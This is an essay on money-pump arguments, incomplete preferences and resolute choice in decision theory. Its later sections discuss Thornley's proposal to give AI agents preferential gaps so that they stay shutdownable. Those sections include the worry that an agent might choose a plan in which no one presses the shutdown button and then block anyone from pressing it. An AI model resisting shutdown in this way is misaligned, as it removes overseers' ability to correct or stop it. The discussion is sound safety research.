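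Dougherty's own money pump does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A seller will offer her strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. By her own preferences, accepting each offer leaves her better off whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three. She ends up with a pint of each flavor, as she began, but has paid the fee. The pump works only if her preferences between flavors do not depend on how many pints she has, so it does not apply to someone choosing a single job. Accepting one offer must also have no effect on how she responds to the others.

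### Paying at the outset

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) answered the objection about trust by reversing the order of the offers. The candidate again starts with A, but now the dean asks for his bribe first, and any trade she accepts ends the series.

```
Node 1 (holds A)
 ├─ pay the bribe ──> A⁻
 └─ refuse ──> Node 2
                ├─ trade A for B ──> B
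                └─ refuse ──> Node 3
                               ├─ trade A for C ──> C
                               └─ refuse ─────────> A
```

At node 3 the candidate would take C, which she prefers to A. At node 2 she would therefore choose B over C. At node 1 she is therefore choosing between A⁻ and B, so she pays the bribe. She could have kept A for free by refusing three times, but she knows that she would not do so.

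At every node of this tree, the move that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore defend the result without assuming anything about how she would behave after a mistake. They need only assume that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, for as long as she has made no irrational move. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. The candidate then arrives at node 2 with her trust in herself intact.
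2. Suppose that refusing at node 2 is rational too. She then expects to choose rationally at node 3, where she would take C. But she could have had B at node 2, and she prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 is not rational after all.
3. At node 2 she would therefore take B. But she could have had A⁻ at node 1, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing at node 1 is not rational either.

The same method fails for the repeated offers, where refusing the first offer leads to B. To show that this refusal is irrational, we would have to show that accepting leads to A⁻. But if accepting is itself irrational, we cannot infer from this what the candidate would do next.

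The sum can be very large. Suppose that the candidate's preferences between the jobs hold even when the one she prefers costs a cent more, whatever she has to pay in total. The dean plans a much longer series of offers. The last offer is C for one cent instead of A for free. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first, which is A for $1,000,000.02. She prefers each offer to what she would end up with if she refused it, so she accepts the first of the 100,000,002 offers and the dean never has to make the rest.

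The upfront pump drains only sophisticated choosers. A myopic candidate sees no reason to pay for what she already holds, so she refuses the bribe. She then refuses B because she prefers A, and finally takes C. A naive candidate also refuses the bribe, because she would never plan to end up with A⁻. The table lists the possible endings for each kind of candidate, assuming the naive one follows the rule described for the standard pump.

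| Pump | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A⁻ | A, C or A⁻ | C |
| Repeated offers | A⁻ | B, C or A⁻ | A⁻ |
| Upfront | C | B or C | A⁻ |

A resolute candidate can avoid A⁻ in all three pumps if she can settle on one of the other endings.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed another defense, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation. An agent who follows it avoids, where possible, any move that might lead to an ending she would not have picked from the full list. The candidate would never pick A⁻ from the full list, so under self-regulation she refuses to pay the bribe. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows refusing to be irrational. He also describes a pump that self-regulation cannot stop.

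Suppose the candidate has a ticket in a draw that gives her an equal chance of job A, B or C. The dean offers to leave her alone for one fee. If she declines, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for two fees, the job she prefers to the one she has drawn. She would accept in every case, trading A for C, B for A or C for B. Declining therefore also gives her a one-third chance of each job, but costs two fees instead of one. She would not have picked either result from the full list, so self-regulation excludes neither, and she pays one fee for a ticket she could have kept for free.

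### Preferences about risk

An agent can also be open to a money pump because of how it ranks risks, even if its preferences are fixed and contain no cycle. Suppose it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. These preferences violate independence, a basic principle of expected utility theory. Independence says that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects should not reverse an agent's preference between them. Here, mixing in an 89% chance of nothing turns the sure $1 million into an 11% chance of $1 million, and the 10/11 chance of $5 million into a 10% chance of $5 million.

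Gustafsson's pump for such preferences takes the following form if the agent starts with the 10% chance of $5 million and the fee is $1,000:

```
Node 1 (holds a 10% chance of $5 million)
 ├─ pay $1,000 to be left alone ──> the same chance, less $1,000
 └─ refuse ──> first draw
                ├─ 89% ──> nothing
                └─ 11% ──> Node 2 (offer of a sure $1 million)
                            ├─ accept ──> $1 million
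                            └─ refuse ──> 10/11 chance of $5 million
```

A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would take the sure million at node 2, so at node 1 it regards refusing as an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the chance it already holds, even after paying $1,000, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have had the same chance and been $1,000 richer however the draws turned out.

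Myopic and naive choosers refuse to pay at node 1, but an exploiter can charge them if he starts them with the 11% chance of $1 million instead. Before the first draw, he charges them $1,000 to swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million. If the 11% event occurs, he charges them another $1,000 to swap what is now a 10/11 chance of $5 million for a sure $1 million. They end up with $998,000 instead of $1 million if the event occurs, and lose $1,000 instead of nothing if it doesn't. These trades work like the two with the 50 and the 100, except that a lucky draw reverses the preference instead of an approaching date. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second trade and refuses the first.

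Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that the arguments from risk assume an agent treats an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance as a 10% chance. An agent that does not multiply the probabilities can have both of the preferences above and still follow its plans consistently. Etchart-Vincent regards this as a respectable way out and notes that people often do not multiply probabilities like this, but this approach makes decision trees hard to calculate.

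The best-known preferences of this kind come from the economist Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This does not commit them to preferring a sure million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so Gustafsson uses a different pump, in which something like a coin toss determines what the agent holds:

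| Coin | The agent holds | For two fees, it would exchange this for |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1 million for certain |

Before the toss, the two columns offer the same chances: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The exchanges therefore gain the agent nothing overall and cost it two fees. But the agent knows it would make them once the coin landed, so it will pay one fee before the toss to avoid the offers.

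### Rare exploiters and agents that notice

Etchart-Vincent doubts that money pumps are a serious problem in practice. She argues that most people are dynamically inconsistent themselves, so one might expect them not to exploit others in ways they would not want to be exploited. If some did, competition among them would push the fees down to almost nothing.

Gustafsson answers that some exploiters are consistent, and that others do not live by the golden rule. But his main reply is that it does not matter how often anyone meets an exploiter. He assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, because rationality should not depend on luck. Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability proves irrationality at all. Even if Gustafsson is right, his reply does not establish how much a real agent could lose.

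When people's preferences shift over time, competition can protect them as well as reduce each exploiter's profit. Gustafsson mentions only the reduced profit and says the victims still lose their money. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, whatever they believe about their own future behavior. The result covers all time-separable preferences, meaning those in which the value of a stretch of time is the sum of the values of its parts. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that when trades cost nothing to arrange, a series that leaves someone strictly worse off is almost never possible. When they do have a cost, such a series is plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later. The woman with the claim to the 50 is therefore much safer if many dealers compete for her business.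 The candidate who can get her contract only from the dean has no such protection, and her preferences are cyclic at a single moment, which is a different problem from tastes that change.

Etchart-Vincent also thinks that people are unlikely to be pumped into ruin, because they would notice the danger and stop trading. This is plausible for a pump that runs for many rounds and whose victim doesn't know what comes next. But in the pumps that work even on agents with foresight, the agent knows every offer from the start, so it has nothing further to discover. In the upfront version, it pays the whole sum in the first transaction, before it has any losses to learn from.

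An agent that foresaw the danger might instead revise its preferences. Gustafsson accepts that this is not irrational, but says it does not vindicate the original preferences. If the candidate has to stop preferring C to A in order to keep her money, the argument against her cycle has succeeded. Davidson and colleagues considered a related defense of Mr. S., that each of his choices might come from a momentary ranking that was rational at the time. They found it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. They would therefore reconsider their verdict if they learned he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices.

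## Agents that leave some comparisons open

The job candidate ranked every pair of contracts and lost money because her rankings ran in a circle. An agent whose rankings don't run in a circle can still end up paying for what it already had if it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Its preferences neither require the trades that lead to this loss nor rule them out, so the agent has to rely on memory to protect itself.

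### Gaps and ties

An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, distinguishes gaps from indifference by making one option slightly better. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer one of them if it gets an eleventh bill. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case she has a gap between the egg and the album.

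We need a further comparison to tell which attitude she has, because she might pick at random between the egg and the album with either one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives an example with ice cream. On Monday he picks at random between pistachio and mint, and on Tuesday between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably takes the mint with chips over the plain mint. If he had been indifferent on the first two days, the two kinds of mint would have been equally good to him.

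Expected utility theory rules out gaps in preferences through its completeness axiom, which requires an agent to like one of any two options at least as much as the other. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who called this axiom "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out when tests like the extra dollar reveal incomplete preferences, and concluded that such tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

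In Broome's example, Abraham can save Isaac by staying at home (A), save him by turning back at the foot of the mountain (A⁻), or sacrifice him (B). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, A is better than A⁻, but B may be neither better nor worse than either. Abraham can therefore give up A for B and later B for A⁻, although he would never have chosen A⁻ over A directly. At the foot of the mountain, A is no longer available, and nothing counts against turning back unless it matters to him that he gave up A.

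### The forgetful trader

Gustafsson discusses the same pattern as a pair of offers, in an example he traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg, B the album and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between A and B and between A⁻ and B.

```
Node 1 (holds A)
 ├─ refuse ─────────> A
 └─ trade A for B ──> Node 2
                       ├─ refuse ──────────> B
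                       └─ trade B for A⁻ ──> A⁻
```

Suppose the agent forgets each trade after making it, and accepts any trade its preferences permit with probability 1/2. It keeps the egg with probability 1/2, trades it for the album and stops there with probability 1/4, and makes both trades with probability 1/4, in which case it has paid a dollar to get its own egg back. Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow the loss without requiring it. He considers it a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up only swapping an album for an egg.

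An agent that looks ahead could refuse the first trade as a precaution. The economist Peter Hammond devised a decision tree in which this doesn't help. The agent first picks which of two choices it will face later, one between A⁻ and B or one between A and B⁻ (the album less a dollar). Whichever it picks, it may end up with a worse version of something it could have had by picking the other. If it makes the later choice at random, the probability of this outcome is 1/2.

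When the offers continue, the total loss depends on which item the dealer takes his fee from. Suppose he removes a small jewel from the egg each time he hands it back, but always supplies the album intact. Eventually the egg is so damaged that the agent prefers the album and refuses to trade back, which stops the pump. The agent then has the intact album, which it doesn't rank below the egg it started with.

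Now suppose that every trade costs $1 in either direction, and that deducting equal sums from both options leaves the gap intact. If the agent has no preference between the egg and the album less $1, it also has none between the egg less $40 and the album less $41. Past fees reduce both options equally, so the pump runs for as long as the agent has money. The width of the gap limits what the dealer can charge for each trade, but not the total. Out of 100 offers, the agent accepts 50 on average and pays about $50, and the total falls between $40 and $60 about 96% of the time. The agent ends up with either the egg, which it could have kept for free, or the album, which it could have had for $1.

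### What each remedy has to remember

The remedy that needs the least memory is to trade only for something better than what one already holds. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, describe such an agent, which will not swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. It needs to know only what it has now, and the dealer cannot exploit it. But it also misses gains. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the dealer would trade the album for it and then give back the egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

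Thornley instead proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the egg for the album, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar. It can still choose freely between the egg and the album, but it has to remember what it has turned down.

He argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the offers in advance, predicts its later choices and has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between C and D. It would have to act against its preferences only if the policy ruled out C for being worse than A and left D, which is worse than C. By transitivity, D would also be worse than A. Since both options would be worse than A, an agent that looked ahead would not have turned A down.

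Thornley later widened this policy into the Caprice Rule, which treats a gap as a disagreement between several ways of ranking the options. The agent must not follow a series of trades if another available series would lead to a result that is at least as good on every ranking and better on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. This rule also secures the extra dollar, because it forbids keeping the plain egg when the agent could have the egg plus a dollar.

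Under the rule, Abraham may stay at home, or he may set out and sacrifice Isaac. Once he has set out, he may not turn back, because turning back is worse than having stayed at home. If he reached the mountain with no memory of the choice he made at home, he could spare Isaac without knowingly breaking the rule.

Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), gives a similar rule a formal treatment. Under his Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent looks at the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The agent therefore needs a record of the plans that were once open to it. Petersen proves several results for agents whose preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it:

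- If the agent knows the whole tree, it can make a new plan at every node, as a naive chooser does, and still never end up with something worse than another outcome it could have had. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable, and any plan that is acceptable later was acceptable at the start.
- The same holds when chance plays a part, if the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
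- An agent that applies the rule through backward induction does not need that condition. Backward induction with a simpler rule, which ignores what was available earlier, does not give the same protection.

Naive choosers did badly in the earlier examples because their preferences changed. Here the preferences are stable, so an agent can safely make new plans as long as it remembers which options it has passed up.

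An agent can also make an evaluative commitment, which means settling the comparison once and keeping the answer. If it decides that the album is at least as good as the egg, it must prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it won't trade back. If it decides that the egg is better, it never trades it for the album. It can forget past offers as long as it remembers the answer. But a simple verdict covers few cases. An agent that has decided only that the egg is better than the album may still be undecided between the egg and the album plus $5, and the dealer can start again with that pair. The agent can settle all such offers at once by setting an exact price, such as valuing the egg at $20 more than the album.

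The table compares these rules in the series of 100 offers at a dollar each and in the pair of offers that leads to the egg plus a dollar.

| Rule | What the agent must remember | Most it can pay in 100 offers | When it could get the egg plus a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random whenever there is a gap | Nothing | $100 | May keep the plain egg |
| Trade only for something better | What it holds now | Nothing | Always keeps the plain egg |
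| Never take an option worse than one given up | The options it has given up | $1 | May keep the plain egg |
| Caprice Rule or Petersen's rule | The plans that were open earlier | $1 | Never keeps the plain egg |
| Settle on an exact price | The price | $1 | Never keeps the plain egg, if it looks ahead |

### Gustafsson's case against gaps

Gustafsson argues that an agent should not need these remedies, because gaps are themselves irrational. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with A⁻ when it could have had A, and he counts this sequence as irrational. He then assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, since otherwise nothing would steer the agent away from the sequence at any moment. Separability implies that the second trade is not the irrational choice, because A is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A⁻. The first trade must therefore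 be irrational. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, so giving up A was irrational even if the agent goes on to keep B.

This gives Gustafsson a principle of precaution. An agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and something it does not prefer to that soured version. He then describes a pump that exploits agents who follow the principle:

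```
Node 1 (holds A)
 ├─ pay $1 to end the offers ──> A less $1
 └─ refuse ──> Node 2
                ├─ pay $2 to end the offers ──> A less $2
                └─ refuse ──> Node 3
                               ├─ trade A for B ──> B
                               └─ refuse ──> Node 4

├─ trade A for B less $1 ──> B less $1

└─ refuse ─────────────────> A
```

At node 4 the agent might choose either option. At node 3, refusing risks leaving it with B less $1 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B, so it takes B. At node 2 it is effectively choosing between A less $2 and B, and it might choose either. At node 1, refusing risks leaving it with A less $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A less $1. It therefore pays a dollar, although refusing at all four nodes would have let it keep A for free. If its preferences persist despite small changes in money, a longer series of choices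 can make the initial payment very large.

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule does not have to pay. At node 4 it remembers that it could have had B, so it will not accept B less $1. This makes it safe to refuse at node 3. It can likewise refuse the earlier offers and finish with A or B. Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on separability, which makes B irrelevant once it is no longer available. He compares caring about unavailable options to caring about sunk costs.

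Rabinowicz challenges the assumption that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts B above both A and A⁻ and one that puts it below both. Trading A for B is right on the first ranking, and trading B for A⁻ is right on the second, but making both trades is wrong on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that if only the sequence is irrational, its irrationality still gives the agent no guidance at either node.

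He also answers the complaint that completeness is too demanding for limited minds. An agent needs only a procedure that can rank any pair of options when asked, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing their sum. This addresses the effort involved, but it doesn't help Abraham, who has made the comparison and found that his values don't determine how the options compare.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so if his case against preferential gaps fails, those arguments do not apply to agents with such gaps. His argument against cyclic preferences does not depend on completeness.

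### Why some designers want gaps

Thornley wants to build gaps into the preferences of artificial agents so that people can shut them down. In his 2025 paper, he cites two theorems that state that, under mild conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when people shut it down. If the agent regards a short run and a long run as exactly equal, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer that run, and it may then resist shutdown. A small improvement to the short run may make it seek shutdown instead.

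If an agent has a gap between two options, slightly improving one does not make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In one of his examples, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible prefers the run with more paperclips when two runs are equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths, however many paperclips each contains. He argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent would not sacrifice paperclips to change its chance of being shut down. This gap remains however much either run is improved or worsened, whereas enough damage to the egg or the album would create a preference between them.

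*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an early test by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. They earn more reward if they vary game length at random and collect coins effectively within each length. Cullen and colleagues concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

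Training an AI system on ordinary data may not teach it to leave some comparisons open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who supply preference data for AI systems generally have to favor one of two alternatives. The data then contain a preference even where the person had none.

### Whether agents would close their gaps

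A designer who relies on gaps in an agent's preferences needs those gaps to last. Many writers on AI safety have expected capable agents to act as if they maximized expected utility, because otherwise they would follow strategies that leave them worse off with no gain in return. Thornley reviewed the theorems these writers cite and found none showing that agents must act this way to avoid such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem, for example, concerns such strategies but assumes that preferences are complete.

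Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps will nevertheless tend to close them. They imagine two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Together, the two behave like a single agent that has a gap wherever they disagree. Both put cheese last and sausage first, but they value the other toppings differently:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
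| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that each could agree in advance to give up a veto, with a lottery to keep the bargain fair.

Suppose the pair will hold mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4, and will then get one offer: anchovy if they hold mushroom, or pepperoni if they hold anchovy. With both vetoes in place, David expects 2.5 and John 1.25. If both give up their vetoes completely, David expects only 2.25, so he would not agree. But if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, and the 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. David then expects 2.75 and John 1.5.

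Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to settle its open comparisons in advance whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. They acknowledge that David and John, oddly, look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. They suggest that this fits an agent that trades without foresight after a designer, evolution or a training process has shaped its preferences. They also assume that David and John agree about which offers are likely.

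Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rather than the gap. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows that pepperoni will follow anchovy will not stay with mushroom. An agent that doesn't look ahead may miss the pepperoni, but because it doesn't know this, it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who does look ahead might still want to close that agent's gaps.

According to Thornley, even the designer gains from closing the gap only if some kinds of offers are likelier than others. Suppose an agent without foresight picks A with probability p and otherwise picks B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, so choosing A is a mistake, and the other half of the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B, so choosing B is a mistake. The agent makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so fixing its choice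 in advance would not help. When one kind of offer is likelier, closing the gap can reduce mistakes, but Thornley points out that giving the agent foresight could reduce them further.

### Offers not known in advance

Wentworth objected that foresight is not enough for the Caprice Rule, because the agent must also know which trades it will be offered. David and John may be offered anchovy for mushroom without knowing whether they will later be able to get pepperoni. He thought this difficulty is easy to miss in small decision trees, because they leave out most of the trades a real agent might meet.

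Thornley treats the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy with probability q, and that the pair would accept it. For David, swapping mushroom for anchovy is then worth 3 − q, and keeping mushroom is worth 1. For John, swapping is worth 1 + 2q, and keeping mushroom is worth 2. If q is at least 1/2, swapping is at least as good for both and better for David, so the Caprice Rule requires it. If q is lower, swapping is better for David but worse for John, so the gap between the two options remains.

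Petersen's results also cover chance events and finite trees of any size, so a more complicated world does not by itself make the approach fail. But the agent still needs to assign probabilities to its future offers, which is hard when there are many. If those probabilities are wrong, the agent may miss gains, as may an agent with complete preferences.

An agent may face offers it never considered. Petersen shows that if the decision tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, its choice between the outcomes that were acceptable at the start remains open. But new outcomes can force it to favor one option over another even though it prefers neither. For example, an agent that has given up the egg may discover that it can now choose only between the album and a soured egg, so it must take the album to avoid ending up with something worse than the egg it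 gave up.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect when options fall into separate classes, with each option comparable to every other option in its class and to none outside it. In trees without chance events, the agent's choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. Thornley's runs of different lengths fall into such classes, but the egg and the album do not, because a badly damaged egg is comparable with both.

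### Acting as if the gaps were closed

In a comment on Petersen's results, Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences that sticks to its plan picks one of the permitted plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences favoring that plan. He saw this as completing the preferences immediately instead of gradually. He worried that such an agent might choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevent anyone from pressing it.

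Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. It might go to the water in the same situation tomorrow. Petersen argues that the options permitted at the start are what matter for shutdown. If the agent is willing to choose either of two runs, it has no reason to give anything up to make one of them more likely. He agrees that this doesn't guarantee that people can shut the agent down, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal for the rest.

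Thornley accepts that an observer can always interpret an agent that avoids such losses in a given tree as having complete preferences there. He argues that this poses no problem for shutdown, because resisting would use time or energy that the agent could have put toward its goals. The agent would therefore already prefer not to resist, and filling in its missing preferences would not reverse that one. This argument fails if resisting takes nothing away from those goals, for instance because the agent has idle computing time.

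He also concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve its gaps. An agent that prefers the egg to the album would object to having this preference reversed, because it would later choose the album. An agent with a gap between them would not object to acquiring a preference for the egg, since it was already willing to choose the egg. Thornley has suggested training agents to preserve their existing pattern of preferences for its own sake, though he says he would not want to rely on this.

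## Whether it can be rational to stick to a plan

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule lets the options it has given up limit what it does next, but it never has to act against a preference. A resolute agent sometimes has to, as in the example with the two rewards, where it waited for the 100 even though by then it valued the 50 twice as highly. Philosophers disagree about whether this was rational.

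### A bargain between selves

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, complained that under the standard theory of rational choice, people have to settle for second best because they can't treat a rule they have adopted as a real constraint. An example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the loss. At the start of her coffee break, an office worker would most like to watch one episode of a series. Her second choice is to watch none, and her last is to watch two, which would leave her work unfinished. Once she has seen one episode, she ranks two first, one second and none last. After the break her original ranking returns. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she foresees that she would go on to watch a second episode, so she watches none. Yet she prefers one episode to none at every moment, so she would always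 prefer a resolution to stop after one, if she kept it, to watching nothing.

McClennen regards such a resolution as cooperation between a person's successive selves. He considers resolve justified when every self likes the result at least as much as the result of sophisticated choice, and at least one self likes it more. The agent with the two rewards meets this condition only if someone is selling it a binding device. In that case, sophisticated choice leaves the agent with 90 on day 13, and every self would rather have the 100 that resolve would bring on the same day. Without the seller, a sophisticated chooser takes the 50. Its later self prefers this to waiting, so resolve would make that self worse off.

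The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar view from Hume's example of two farmers. Farmer A's field ripens first. If B helps him harvest it, A will prefer not to return the favor when B's field ripens. B foresees this and refuses, so each harvests alone, though both would rather have helped each other. A could get B's help by sincerely assuring him that he will help in return, but only if A reasons in a way that would lead him to keep that assurance. Gauthier therefore judges procedures for deliberating by how well they serve an agent's preferences, and counts an act as rational if the best procedure leads to it. Under the procedure he favors, an agent keeps an assurance if doing so would leave him no worse off than if he had never given it. A is better off exchanging help with B than harvesting alone, so he helps B in return.

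Under the same procedure, the office worker should stop after one episode, since even then she prefers one to none. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that the farmers' preferences stay the same and provide a fixed standard for comparing procedures, whereas hers change. Once she wants the second episode, a procedure that allows it serves her best. Gauthier later pointed out that even at that moment she wants to stop after one episode tomorrow and the day after. But this supports only a procedure that limits her to one episode on other days and allows a second today.

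McClennen's bargain has a different problem, which concerns who the parties are. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer whose neighbor has harvested half his field unasked, hoping for help in return. If they are one agent who has changed her mind, keeping the bargain means acting on preferences she no longer has. It is hard to see how the later self could be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, as the bargain requires, but not so close that her new preferences simply replace the old ones.

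### Why plans should be stable

Bratman argues that people do better with plans they don't keep reopening, because they have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later conduct. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers how far this reasoning applies to someone whose policy is to drink one glass of wine at dinner so that she can work afterwards. Faced with a second glass, she wants it just this once. If she never reconsiders the policy, a sensible habit of not reconsidering explains why she refuses. If she does reconsider, there is a presumption in favor of the policy, but Bratman concedes that a clear preference for something else normally defeats it, and he calls it "policy worship" to hold otherwise.

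Bratman thinks two further considerations can still favor the policy of refusing a second glass. The drinker knows that she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, and planners normally identify with how they will see things later. Her desire for the glass also affects her thinking only this evening, whereas the policy organizes her conduct over time and so has a better claim to represent where she stands. Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* explains that Bratman wanted a position between resolution, which he thought leaves people unable to respond to a new assessment of their options, and sophistication, which he thought cannot explain why they should sometimes stick to a plan.

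The more stable preference does not always deserve this authority. A woman may decide after careful thought to give birth without an epidural and then ask for one during labor. Her request may reflect what she cares about better than her earlier decision did. Resisting temptation also may not require a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman about someone who breaks off writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never determines whether she finishes the memo, but she must stop in time to finish it. She can stop at any of many moments without having chosen one in advance.

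### The toxin and the hitchhiker

These accounts disagree about Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays a person a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make her ill for a day, whether or not she goes on to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen hold that if she did well to adopt the plan, rationality requires her to drink. Even with the day's illness, the million dollars leaves her better off than if she had never formed the intention. Her preferences also stay the same throughout, so no one can object that her standard has shifted. Bratman's concern with regret supports not drinking. If she gets the money and doesn't drink, she is rich and healthy and has nothing to regret. But if she can foresee that she won't drink, she cannot form the intention, and she gets no money.

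According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find it implausible that drinking the toxin is rational, and count this against Gauthier and McClennen. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a model to find the best course of action, but concluded that the result is irrational and therefore useless to a rational player. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes two obstacles. It may be impossible to have the intention at all, or it may only be impossible to form it rationally, in which case hypnosis could still produce it. Kavka rules out hypnotists, but a superstitious person who fears bad luck if she takes the money and doesn't drink might form the intention easily.

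Derek Parfit described a related case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveler's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver around could rescue him for a large reward, which the traveler can pay only once he is home. The traveler is a hopeless liar, so the driver can tell whether he will pay. Once he is home, he gains nothing by paying. If he always does what is best for himself at the time, he cannot promise convincingly, and the driver leaves him behind.

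A disposition to pay can be worth having even if the driver sometimes misjudges travelers. Suppose that the rescue is worth 10,000 to the traveler, that the reward is 1,000, and that the driver predicts correctly with probability p. A traveler who would pay gains 9,000 with probability p, and one who would not pay gains 10,000 with probability 1 − p. The first does better on average if 9,000p exceeds 10,000(1 − p), which is true when p is above about 53%. Unlike drinking the toxin, paying benefits someone else, so a traveler who cares about his word may want to pay, and the case tests his resolve only if he doesn't want to.

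Parfit thought it could be rational to give oneself a disposition to act irrationally, but he did not conclude that paying is rational. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him irrational, and he begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was wise, but that does not make the man's begging rational. Gauthier and McClennen need to explain why a good disposition justifies the acts that follow from it in the toxin case but not in the drug case.

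### What a resolute agent does at the later node

Gustafsson thinks resolve stops looking plausible once its defenders say exactly how it works, and he finds six versions in the literature. His main test is the upfront money pump, in which the job candidate can keep contract A without bribing the dean only if she turns down C at the last node, even though she prefers C to A.

On the simplest version, she refuses C even though she prefers it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, so nothing else could outweigh her preference. Gauthier would reply that she is still better off than if she had never adopted the plan. But as Bratman pointed out, this comparison no longer matters at the last node, where she can have either A or C and prefers C.

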